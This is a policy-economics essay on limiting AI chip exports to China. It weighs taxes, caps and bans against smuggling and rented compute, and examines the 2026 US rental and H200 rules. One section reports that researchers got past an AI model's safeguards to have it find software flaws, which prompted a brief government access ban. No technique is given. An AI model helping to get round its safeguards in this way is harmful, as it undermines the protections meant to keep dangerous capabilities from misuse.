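The tax is better only if b is larger than d(1 + 3κ). Without smuggling, κ is zero and this condition is Weitzman's rule. If smugglers could meet all the extra demand, κ would be 1 and the choice between a tax and a cap would make no difference. The table applies the formula to the running example, with legal exports averaging 500,000 chips under both policies.

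| Chips smuggled per $1,000 of price gap | Average number smuggled | Tax's advantage, flat harm | Tax's advantage, steep harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $200 million | −$400 million |
| 10,000 | 91,000 | $130 million | −$560 million |
| 25,000 | 200,000 | $60 million | −$700 million |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | −$50 million | −$800 million |

In the third row, the rival gets between 620,000 and 780,000 chips under the cap and between 460,000 and 940,000 under the tax. The cap no longer fixes the rival's total exactly, but the total still varies much less than it does under the tax.

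Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of which row is realistic. It estimates that smugglers brought 280,000 chips into China in 2025. If those chips cost about $31,000 each outside China and sold for 1.5 to 2 times as much inside, smugglers supplied 9,000 to 18,000 chips per $1,000 of price gap. That range includes the second row and is below the third. However, the chip estimate is very uncertain, and smuggling may not rise in proportion to the price gap.

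Smuggling also affects how many legal chips to allow. In the third row, the 200,000 smuggled chips raise the harm from the next chip by $8,000 if harm is steep, which is a reason to allow fewer. But every 100 extra legal chips lower the Chinese price enough to displace 20 smuggled ones, so they add only 80 to the rival's total. Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand seemed to fall at first when Washington lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025.

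### Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, for example by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia and sending its data over the internet. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity this way was not an export. The Bureau's May guidance (2026) said that companies headquartered in China needed a licence to receive advanced chips even outside China, but it did not require bona fide data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

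A tax or cap on chips sold to China misses these rentals because the chips go to another country and usually belong to another company. It also encourages renting. Spread over four years of constant use, a $20,000 tax comes to about 57 cents an hour, which a Chinese company could avoid by renting. To treat buying and renting equally, a government would have to charge about the same amount on each hour of rental.

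Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk estimated about a million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the figure between 670,000 and 9 million. The upper figure is roughly what American cloud companies might have left for China to rent after serving American AI developers, rather than an estimate of actual rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency began mapping these rentals in August 2026.

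A rented chip can train a model as well as an owned one, and the customer can keep the finished model. But the owner of a rented chip can cut off access later, while nobody can recall a chip delivered to China. If Chinese companies could rent as much computing power as they wanted for little more than the cost of owning it, export limits would mostly change where the chips were located. The harm from exporting one more chip would then be only the extra harm from China owning it instead of renting it.

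### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended American export controls to rented compute from 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case. Data centres that already supplied such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

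The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the threshold applies to a single data centre or a group that works as one, and that an operator may need a licence if it starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. The rule therefore makes it hard to rent enough linked chips for a very large training run, but it doesn't limit the total that Chinese companies can rent in smaller amounts.

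The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, because the Bureau considers them less dangerous. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Sales to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports them.

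One gap in the export controls is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to bring remote access under the controls (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

The rule affected business immediately. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm of that name had identified $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by early December. Some of that business may resume once operators get licences, and the figure doesn't measure how much compute Chinese companies lost.

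Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling and an end to H200 licences would raise America's compute lead over China in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. If American compute stayed the same, this would halve China's compute. The estimate combines all three measures, so it doesn't show how much the rental rule would achieve alone.

Closing off rentals would also raise China's demand for exported chips while reducing its total compute. An unexpected loss of rentals, like an unexpected shortage of Chinese-made chips, favours a tax over a cap. If officials can predict the loss, they can raise the cap instead.

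### Locating chips and counting their use

Location verification could make smuggling easier to detect. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China.

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* says that advanced chips already have the functions needed for location checks, which reveal only a chip's approximate location. A chip that stops replying may have been smuggled or may just be offline, but officials can use the missing replies to decide which chips to investigate. Burga proposes letting each company in certain countries import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence if the chips have approved security features, and only 200 if they don't.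 Burga would not rely on such features to make sales to China or Russia safe, because a state with physical access to the chips might defeat the features.

Customers may also distrust chips that report their location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that a badly designed requirement could weaken confidence in American technology. The draft Chip Security Act, which the paper discusses, would postpone more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, until after a feasibility study.

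Verification would help enforce a tax as well as a cap, because both depend on knowing which chips went to China. If it raised the cost of smuggling, it would move the example towards the top row of the table. But it would not prevent rentals, because a chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a Chinese company uses it to train a model.

Customs records also don't show who rents the chips after they are imported. Epoch AI began publishing estimates of national chip imports from such records in October 2026, which should make large diversions easier to spot. ChinaTalk argues that the government needs cloud companies to identify their customers, much as banks do. The November rule is a step towards this because it requires data centres to check who owns or controls the companies they serve.

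Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax must be based on something measurable, and that companies may move their computing to wherever the tax is lowest. A tax on rented compute would therefore need the cooperation of the countries that host the data centres, or a condition attached to the original export of the chips. Both a tax and a cap on rentals would need records of which company used how many chips and for how long.

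## When the right quantity is zero

A government that can't keep such records may prefer to forbid the trade. Weitzman's comparison doesn't help with that decision, because it assumes some trade is worth having and covers only how to control the amount. A ban is right when officials expect even the first chip to do more harm than it is worth.

The best cap is zero when the first chip does at least as much harm as its expected value. In the earlier derivation the best cap was (a − c) / (b + d), where a is the expected value of the first chip and c is the harm it does. The slopes b and d appear only in the denominator, so they can make the best cap smaller but never zero. The steep harm line in the running example starts at zero, so some exports are worthwhile however fast harm rises afterwards. A constant harm of $35,000 a chip would justify a ban, even though constant harm is otherwise the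 best case for a tax. The exception is when each additional chip does less harm as the rival gets more compute. Officials then have to compare total value and harm at different export quantities, not just for the first chip.

### A tax high enough to stop sales

A high enough tax has the same effect as a ban. In the running example, the first chip is worth $30,000 at expected demand and $34,000 when demand is strong. A $30,000 tax stops all sales at expected demand but still allows 200,000 chips to be sold when demand is strong. A $34,000 tax stops sales in both cases. Neither tax would stop sales if a crash programme made every chip worth $20,000 more than expected.

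| Policy | Exports at expected demand | Exports when demand is strong | Exports in a crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 tax | 0 | 200,000 | 1 million |
| $34,000 tax | 0 | 0 | 800,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Officials can ban exports without knowing how high demand could go, but a tax would have to be $50,000 to match the ban in every column. If the government instead charged a percentage of revenue, a seller with production costs of $5,000 a chip would keep exporting at expected demand until the charge reached about 86 percent.

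But the sales a tax allows can be worth more than the harm they do. Suppose the first chip does $30,000 of harm, and the harm from each additional chip rises by $1,000 for every 100,000 sold. When demand is strong, the 200,000 chips sold under the $30,000 tax are worth an average of $32,000 each and do an average of $31,000 of harm each, so the tax beats a ban by $100 million on average. If the harm rises by $4,000 instead, the same tax does $200 million worse than a ban on average. A tax of about $32,700 would then be better than a ban, because only 67,000 chips would be sold when demand is strong.

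If harm doesn't change with demand, a ban is strictly better than every tax only when the first chip's harm exceeds its value even at the strongest demand. If strong demand comes from a military build-up, the harm rises too, and these figures understate the case for a ban.

### Whether the first chip does that much harm

The most direct argument for a ban has three premises: that chips sold to a rival will reach its armed forces or intelligence agencies, that those agencies couldn't get the same computing power another way, and that the damage from each chip will exceed the roughly $30,000 it is worth to the seller's country.

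Governments at war have often doubted the first premise for particular goods. MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* explains that a country can safely trade a product with its enemy if the war will end before the enemy turns the gains into military strength. Britain expected a short war in 1914 and at first let its firms sell Germany cotton, jute and steel. That reasoning is weaker for chips, because the AI rivalry has no expected end date and a data centre can use a new chip at once.

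The second premise is the weakest. On ChinaTalk's central estimate, China already has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, so its armed forces could take over existing chips for their most urgent work. The "first" exported chip would then free up computing for something less important. The relevant harm is the harm from adding one chip to that stock, which could still be large if the stakes are high enough.

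### Military and distortion centrality

*Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) models trade in dual-use goods, which have both military and civilian uses. Each country's welfare depends on what its households consume and on how well it does in a military contest. A country does better in the contest the more military goods it has relative to its rival. Export taxes make the rival's military goods more expensive, but they can also raise prices at home.

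Their term "military centrality" means the share of a good's sales that ends up with the foreign military, including sales through other companies. A chip counts even if it goes into a server first and then to a defence contractor. "Distortion centrality" is the share of sales that returns to the exporting country inside imported products. For illustration, they suppose that about 20 cents of each dollar of American chip exports to China goes to the Chinese military and about 10 cents comes back to the United States in electronics.

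Leaving out other taxes and the effects of one good's price on another's sales, their formula for the best export tax is

**Tax as a share of the final price = (1 + w × military centrality − distortion centrality) / σ**

Here σ is the percentage by which foreign purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent, and w is what the home country would pay to make the foreign military's purchases a dollar more expensive. In the simplest version, w equals home military spending divided by foreign military spending. The 1 represents the profit a country can make by selling at a high price, which Nvidia already earns through its margin.

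With 20 and 10 cents, a σ of 3 and equal military budgets, security adds only about 3 percent of the price to the tax, or $1,000 on a $30,000 chip. The tax becomes very large as the numerator approaches σ, and beyond that point no finite tax is high enough. The limit is reached at a w of 10.5 when σ is 3, and at a w of 2 when buyers have few alternatives and σ is only 1.3. A good substitute therefore weakens the case for a ban, because taxing the American chip does less to raise the foreign military's costs.

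A ban can also be right when the best tax is high but not high enough to stop all exports. Alekseev and Lin point out that a government limited to free trade or a ban may have to choose the ban as the second-best policy. In the running example, the best tax or cap is far better than a ban, but a ban is far better than unrestricted sales. The United States partly faces this limitation because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, although Congress and the Commerce Department can still use caps.

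### What their estimates imply for chips

Alekseev and Lin also estimate how much the United States values winning a conflict with China. They assume that the government sets its military budget so that the last dollar of defence is worth as much as a dollar left to households. From the 2018 budgets they infer that winning is worth 2.5 times America's annual GDP, or roughly $50 trillion. The estimate depends heavily on which weapons they count, and falls to 36 percent of GDP if they leave out existing stockpiles and allies.

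One estimate, based on changes in Western military spending since 1950, is that extra military strength has diminishing returns, with an exponent of about 0.5 in the contest formula used earlier. If that exponent also applied to compute, the first exported H200 would do about $37,000 of expected harm for every $1 trillion at stake, and the two-millionth about $24,000. The harm would be high enough to justify a ban even though each further chip would do less. If compute decided just 2 percent of a $50 trillion contest, $1 trillion would be at stake, and the first chip would do more harm than it was worth.

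Nobody has measured that 2 percent, and an exponent based on tanks and aircraft may be wrong for AI. Still, the calculation shows how someone could reasonably support a ban without believing in any threshold or sudden jump.

Alekseev and Lin's ranking of individual goods supports a more cautious answer. They scored each good from 0 to 1 by dividing its military centrality in the American economy by how easily importers can switch to another supplier. The chance that a good was on the European Union's 2018 list of dual-use goods rose from 5 percent for the lowest-ranked goods to 50 percent for the highest. The scores accounted for 85 percent of the variation in average listing rates across the ranking, compared with 35 percent for a good's direct sales to the military.

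Aluminium powder ranked first, with a score that implied a tax of nearly 200 percent, while the score for tanks implied about 130 percent. No government would sell tanks to a rival at that tax rate, so these figures are probably more useful for deciding which goods to restrict first than how much to restrict them. They also depend on the assumption that military budgets are equal.

Among the goods that the European Union considers critical on the battlefield, semiconductors ranked lower than radio electronics, with average scores of 74 percent and 95 percent. Alekseev and Lin think this is because armies can substitute civilian chips and stockpile them easily. They add that Nvidia's AI chips may be a bottleneck for innovation but not for making weapons. Their scores use 2018 data, put AI processors in the same category as ordinary chips, and don't count the spread of knowledge. So the ranking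 is good evidence against banning semiconductors in general, but it provides little evidence about the chips that Washington restricts.

### Keeping the number near zero

Another argument for a ban is that the early chips do most of the damage, so a partial limit would give up sales without preventing much harm. This argument works only if the government can keep the rival's total very low. In the earlier example, where the first chip did $48,000 of harm and later ones did less, a ban was better than unrestricted sales for a rival with no chips. But that advantage disappears once the rival has about 140,000 chips, the number Grunewald and Fist estimated smugglers brought into China in 2024 alone. China is well past that point by every estimate, so the argument fits a small country with almost no AI chips better than China.

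A ban may be easier to enforce than a tax or a cap. If every advanced chip in a Chinese data centre is illegal, finding one is evidence of an offence. If some are legal, investigators also have to work out whether the chips they found were licensed or taxed, and smugglers can hide their chips among legal shipments. Suppose proving a case in court costs an agency $30,000, and checking the records costs another $40,000. An agency that values a conviction at $50,000 would pursue cases under a ban, but not under a tax or a cap, where each case would cost $70,000. A ban can then be the better choice even if a tax or a cap would work better when fully enforced.

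Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, object that prohibition is expensive too. Using illegal drugs as their main example, they show that a tax could reduce sales by more than the best-run prohibition, even if some sellers go underground to avoid it. Both policies raise the price, but the government collects the increase under a tax, while sellers under a prohibition spend it on avoiding detection and bearing punishment. If purchases fall by 1.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, then even when enforcement costs the government nothing, a ban is worth enforcing in their model only if one more unit is worth less than a third of its price to society.

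Most of this objection doesn't apply to chips. Becker and colleagues count the sellers' costs and the buyers' satisfaction as part of the country's welfare, whereas the US government has little reason to mind if Chinese buyers pay more or smugglers waste their money. But it would still have to pay for investigators and courts, and enforcement would never be complete.

In the smuggling example, the first chip in China would sell for $15,000 more than elsewhere, and each further 100,000 chips, legal or smuggled, would narrow that gap by $1,000. If smugglers bring in 10,000 chips for every $1,000 of gap, they would still bring in about 136,000 under a ban, with a gap of about $13,600. A cap of 500,000 legal chips would narrow the gap to about $9,100 and reduce smuggling to about 91,000 chips. For smuggling to be as high under the cap as under the ban, the cover from legal trade would have to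 raise the number smuggled at any given gap by almost 60 percent. That seems possible if licensed chips are hard to trace, but location checks or a register of serial numbers would make it less likely.

### What allies and companies learn from a ban

Supporters also value a ban because it may help persuade allies to cooperate. Washington wants them to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and their companies lose sales when they do. Allied governments may refuse if American companies are selling China the same kind of product. A ban also gives chip designers less reason to develop products for China if they expect it to last.

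CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that, historically, countries rarely imposed export controls alone. They agreed on lists of sensitive goods through bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and didn't use controls to bargain. A government that sells exceptions may find it harder to persuade others that the danger is serious.

Cooperation seems to matter a great deal. In Alekseev and Lin's simulations, the best unilateral export taxes improved the relative military strength of the United States by 1.7 percent and China's by 2.1 percent. When America's allies joined in, US policy had about three times the effect of China's. Reshipping through third countries cut the effects by more than half. These results support agreeing on a common policy, but it doesn't have to be a ban. Allies could agree on a cap, although they might argue over who gets to export under it.

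A permanent ban also leaves a government with nothing to withdraw in a crisis. *Power and Resilience* (Kooi, 2024) models two countries that bargain over a prize and fight only if they fail to agree. A country can strengthen its position by keeping trade taxes low in peace and promising to raise them in a conflict. The rival then has more to lose from fighting and will concede more to avoid it.

Kooi's argument is a better reason to allow some rentals than to allow exports, because the owner of rented chips can cut off access when a conflict starts, while exported chips keep working. This holds only if the rival doesn't gain too much from the rentals before then.

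### Chip type, buyer and use

Governments rarely ban a whole category of trade, because the first unit sold does much more harm with some buyers than with others. Suppose a tenth of Chinese demand comes from companies that supply the armed forces, and each chip they buy does $105,000 of harm. Each chip sold to anyone else does $5,000 of harm, so the average is $15,000. Both groups are willing to pay the same prices. If officials tax all buyers equally, the best tax is $15,000 per chip, which leaves the exporting country $5.6 billion better off than a total ban would. If they ban sales to the military suppliers and tax everyone else $5,000 per chip, the gain over a total ban is $14.1 billion.

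That approach depends on keeping chips away from the banned companies. If they still get more than about three-quarters of the chips they would have bought at the lower tax, the uniform tax is better.

American lists of restricted foreign companies roughly follow this logic. Alekseev and Lin ranked the companies' industries by how much of their output goes to the military. The industries of companies on the list of military end users averaged the 77th percentile. The average was the 62nd for the broader Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive controlled goods. But companies can get around such lists by setting up a subsidiary or buying through an intermediary, so officials have to keep updating them.

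A ban by chip type is easier to apply, because officials can measure a chip's performance before it leaves the factory. It makes sense only if the banned chips do more harm per dollar of value than the permitted ones. If two slower chips were as useful and as dangerous as one fast chip, for the same total price, buyers would switch to the slower chips and the ban would achieve little. Fast chips with fast connections may do more harm per dollar of value because they are easier to combine for a very large training run.

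Bans on particular uses of chips are the hardest for officials to check, because a company can switch the same chip to a new use overnight. The exemption for recommender systems in the November 2026 rental rule relies on data centres knowing what their customers run.

### The June 2026 ban on two AI models

Chatham House expects buyers to get round any single control, and recommends controlling access to AI models as well as chips. The United States tried controlling access to models in June 2026, and the ban affected far more people than it was meant to stop. Anthropic had released two versions of its most capable model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence.

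On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. It took effect at once. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

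Fortune (2026) reported that officials then narrowed the ban on 26 June by clearing Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the 18-day-old controls on 30 June, once the company had trained a new filter to block the technique that caused the alarm.

It is hard to judge how much harm the ban prevented. The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it had an obvious interest in that result. Tech Policy Press notes that the government's letter was never published, and cites a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

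The drawbacks are easier to see. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses and government users in allied countries losing access without warning. They also report the French president saying that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. They compare this with satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that the United States would deny access to GPS led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo.

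Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, point out that the Chinese developer Z.ai released a model the day after the ban and advertised it as free of borders. They call this a response to the ban. The advertising may have been, but training such a model takes longer than a day. CEPA and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also expected foreign customers to turn to Chinese models, though neither measured how many did.

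A chip exporter can usually do better than Anthropic could, because it has a delivery address for each order and can hold back one shipment without stopping the rest. But bans on particular buyers can also affect other buyers. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers dropped Chinese customers who were not on the banned list.

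## Combining a tax with a cap, and the American rules of 2026

A government can ban sales of a chip to some buyers, cap the number sold to the rest, and tax each one sold under the cap. The United States has done roughly this with Nvidia's H200 since January 2026. The economic case for combining a tax with a cap is that they fail in different circumstances, so each can limit the damage when the other fails.

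### A cap with a tax beneath it

In the steep-harm example, a cap of 500,000 chips allows too few exports when demand is strong and too many when it is weak. A $20,000 tax makes the opposite mistakes. The government could instead charge $17,333 a chip and cap exports at about 567,000. When demand is weak, the tax limits exports to 433,000 and the cap has no effect. When demand is strong, the tax alone would allow 833,000, but the cap limits them to 567,000. A government that knew demand in advance would choose these same two totals. The combination is worth $133 million more on average than the best cap and $533 million more than the best tax.

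The combination works perfectly only because the example has two states of demand and the policy has two numbers to set. Suppose there is a third, equally likely state in which demand is what officials expected. The ideal totals are then 433,000, 500,000 and 567,000 chips. The best combination keeps the tax at $17,333 but lowers the cap to 533,000, and the resulting total is about 33,000 chips away from the ideal in two of the three states. On average, this combination falls $22 million short of the ideal, compared with $89 million for the best cap alone.

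The combination does less well when demand has more than two possible states. If demand were spread evenly over a range, with the same variance as in the two-state example, the best combination would be a tax of about $16,900 and a cap of about 538,000. It would fall $59 million short of the ideal, compared with $133 million for the best cap alone.

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed a more general version for pollution. Firms trade licences, and the government pays them for each unused licence and fines them for each unit of unlicensed pollution. The payment sets a minimum price for polluting, as a tax beneath a cap does, and the fine sets a maximum. With several types of licence, each with its own payment and fine, the price can rise in steps that follow the harm line closely. This removes most of the remaining error, but only if officials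 know the harm line well enough to place the steps.

Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, observe that economists have proposed many inventive schemes of this sort but regulators rarely use them. They study simpler charges that rise with the amount each firm pollutes. The charge should rise more steeply when the regulator is less sure of the industry's overall costs, and less steeply when firms visibly differ. For chips, a steeply rising charge would limit a surge in total demand, but it would also keep chips from the buyers that value them most.

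### Price ceilings and auctions

Climate economists have mostly favoured a price ceiling. Pizer proposed giving out a fixed number of carbon permits and selling more at a set price to anyone who wanted them, which would limit how expensive the cap could become. A ceiling also works in the two-state chip example, where a cap of 433,000 with unlimited extra licences at $22,667 each gives the ideal number of exports whether demand is weak or strong.

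The two designs allow very different numbers of exports when demand is much stronger than planned. In the earlier example of a crash programme, which makes every chip worth $20,000 more, the policy with a price ceiling allows exports of about 1.37 million chips, while the cap with a tax beneath it still limits them to 567,000. A government that fears a sudden military build-up should therefore prefer the cap with a tax beneath it.

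The government could get the same result as a tax beneath a cap by auctioning 567,000 licences and refusing bids below $17,333. If there were only a few large bidders, this reserve price would also stop the licence price from falling as low as the $15,000 in the earlier example.

Letting companies resell their licences would move chips to the buyers that value them most. But a company that officials had rejected could then buy a licence from an approved company, so each resale would need the same checks as the original sale.

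### A cap that moves with American sales

An indexed cap moves with some other quantity. For example, a government might limit exports to half of American sales. An indexed cap is better than a fixed one if the index provides information about the best number of exports, but otherwise it only makes exports less predictable.

Let z be the amount by which the index moves the cap away from its average, and let u be the demand shock, as before. Then

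**Expected advantage of an indexed cap over a fixed one = covariance of u and z − (b + d) × variance of z / 2**

Suppose the cap is indexed to American sales, which are equally likely to move it from 500,000 chips to 400,000 or 600,000. If those sales are unrelated to Chinese demand, the indexed cap does $300 million worse than a fixed one under steep harm and $150 million worse under flat harm. If an AI boom always raises demand in both countries, the indexed cap does $100 million better under steep harm and $250 million better under flat harm. The indexed cap breaks even if the two markets move in the same direction about seven times in eight under steep harm, or about seven times in ten under flat harm.

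Newell and Pizer derived a similar condition for carbon limits tied to national income. They found that these limits did better than fixed ones for about half of the largest emitting countries.

American sales can also indicate how harmful exports would be. If the danger depends on the ratio of Chinese to American compute, the cap should rise with American sales even if Chinese demand hasn't changed. If it depends only on China's own compute, a cap that follows American sales would loosen for no good reason.

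### The H200 rule

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its similar MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Two documents put this into effect on 15 January 2026, one covering licences and the other payment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level. Faster chips are still effectively banned. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't use the rule to sell a new model designed for China, as the H20 was.

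An exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Total exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States since the model's launch, measured in processing performance. The buyer must not be a military user and must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before export.

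The checks on buyers are potentially the most valuable part. In the last section's example, separating military suppliers from other buyers was worth far more than choosing correctly between a tax and a cap. The rule also forbids cloud companies from passing on the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of a model trained on the chips to customers the licence doesn't disclose, unless the Bureau agrees. But American officials would find it hard to verify compliance inside a Chinese data centre.

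The approvals also raise doubts about how strictly officials applied the checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The approvals may still have been lawful, because a company on that list isn't automatically a military user under the export rules.

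The condition about American customers is stricter than economics alone would suggest. If a Chinese company would pay $10,000 more for a chip than an American company would, the gain from exporting it could exceed the harm, but the rule still gives the American buyer priority. That priority may be sensible if American compute has security benefits that its price doesn't reflect, but compliance is difficult to certify honestly when Nvidia expects shortages until 2028.

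Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, raised the shortage of memory chips in a letter on 14 January, citing memory makers who said AI had used up their production capacity (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The rule's test for diverted production mentions only foundries, the factories that make processors, but a memory shortage that delayed American orders would violate the separate ban on delays.

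### An import tariff on chips that leave

The 25 percent charge comes from a presidential proclamation, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, which imposed it as a duty on imports of certain advanced chips. The licensing rule doesn't mention it. The duty doesn't apply to chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products or government use. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the dutiable chips as those "not intended for use in the United States".

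The two documents work together because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that officials still refuse, by default, shipments to China from any country other than the United States. A licensed H200 must therefore enter the United States for testing, and Nvidia owes the duty when it does. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out.

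A 25 percent duty can collect less than a 25 percent share of revenue, because it applies to a chip's declared value at import rather than its selling price. If a chip enters at a declared value of $24,000 and sells for $30,000 with the duty included, the government gets $6,000, which is 20 percent of the selling price.

### How the rate was set

The charge would be a corrective tax if officials had based it on the harm they expected from each chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, instead described a negotiation to congressional investigators, who released the transcript on 4 December 2026. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports Huang as saying that the president asked for 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and the president settled on 25.

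Neither the rule nor the proclamation contains an estimate of the harm, though officials might have made one without telling Nvidia, and Huang has a financial stake in the matter. Huang also said that Nvidia would pay the same 25 percent on its more powerful Blackwell chips if the government asked. A charge based on harm would probably be different for a chip several times as powerful.

The table applies the rates they discussed to the running example with flat harm, a production cost of $5,000 a chip and no cap. The last row shows the rate that reduces exports to the best number.

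| Government's share of revenue | Equivalent tax per chip | Exports | Government revenue | Result for the country compared with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | $880 | 1.46 million | $4.5 billion | −$10.0 billion |
| 25 percent | $1,670 | 1.42 million | $7.4 billion | −$8.9 billion |
| 50 percent | $5,000 | 1.25 million | $14.1 billion | −$4.7 billion |
| 80 percent | $20,000 | 500,000 | $12.0 billion | +$3.8 billion |

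Bargaining the rate down from 50 percent to 25 therefore reduced the treasury's revenue far more than it changed the number of chips exported. Unless chips are scarce, the 25 percent charge is also too low to work as the tax in a combined policy. The $17,333 tax in the steep-harm example would take about 78 percent of revenue. At 25 percent, exports would reach the cap in both states of demand, so the combination would restrict exports no better than a cap alone.

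### Half of American sales or a tenth of American compute

The Bureau wrote that its conditions should ensure China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The cap of half of American shipments guarantees this only for each chip model separately. It doesn't count the chips China makes, smuggles or rents. It also doesn't count the newer chips that American companies buy instead of H200s, which probably widen the American lead.

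The cap rises as long as Americans keep buying the chip model. Each H200 shipped to an American customer allows another half an H200 to go to China. Because the count runs from the model's launch, the cap never falls, and it becomes fixed once American customers have moved on to newer chips. A different chip model of similar speed would have its own cap.

The index also gives the seller a reason to influence it. In the running example, permission to export one more chip is worth $20,000 to Nvidia when exports stand at 500,000. If the cap were binding at that level, each extra H200 sold in the United States would be worth another $10,000 to the company, which could discount the chips at home to sell more in China. The discounts would also put more compute in American hands, so they aren't purely a loophole.

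Moolenaar had proposed a true limit on the compute ratio five months before the rule, in an August 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He suggested keeping China's total compute to no more than 10 percent of America's, counting both the chips China makes and those sold to it. Officials would approve or refuse licences according to how much each sale added to that total. He also suggested allowing only chips slightly better than the best China could make in commercial quantities, hoping to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. He warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", arguing that earlier controls paid too much attention to individual chips and too little to the total.

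Counting Chinese production makes economic sense. If Chinese factories make 100,000 fewer chips than expected in the steep-harm example, the best response is to allow between 67,000 and 100,000 more American chips, depending on how much the shortage raises their value. Moolenaar's limit would allow 100,000 more, while a cap on exports alone would allow no extra chips. Moolenaar's limit would tighten in the same way if Chinese production grew.

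The total is hard to measure. Moolenaar wanted an annual intelligence assessment of China's output, but estimates of Huawei's production for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. An error of that size would change the export allowance by nearly 500,000 H200s.

The limit also depends heavily on which chips count. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, excluding the chips it rented abroad. Even if the United States owned every AI chip outside China, a tenth of its total would be about the same number, leaving almost no room for exports. If officials also excluded ChinaTalk's estimated 452,000 smuggled chips, as a literal reading of the letter would allow, there could be room for nearly half a million. If they counted rented chips, China would already be well over the limit.

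A ratio would let China's compute grow along with America's. If the United States added 17 million H100-equivalents in a year, the limit on China's total would rise by 1.7 million. That is reasonable if the danger depends on who is ahead, but if a certain amount of compute is enough to do great damage, a fixed limit on China's total would be safer.

### When Beijing sets the number

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and officials approved more than 879,000. Nearly 580,000 were H200s, and the rest were other Nvidia and AMD chips. Exporting all the H200s would comply with the rule only if Nvidia had shipped at least 1.16 million H200s to American users. It would also increase the compute inside China by about a third, according to ChinaTalk's central estimate.

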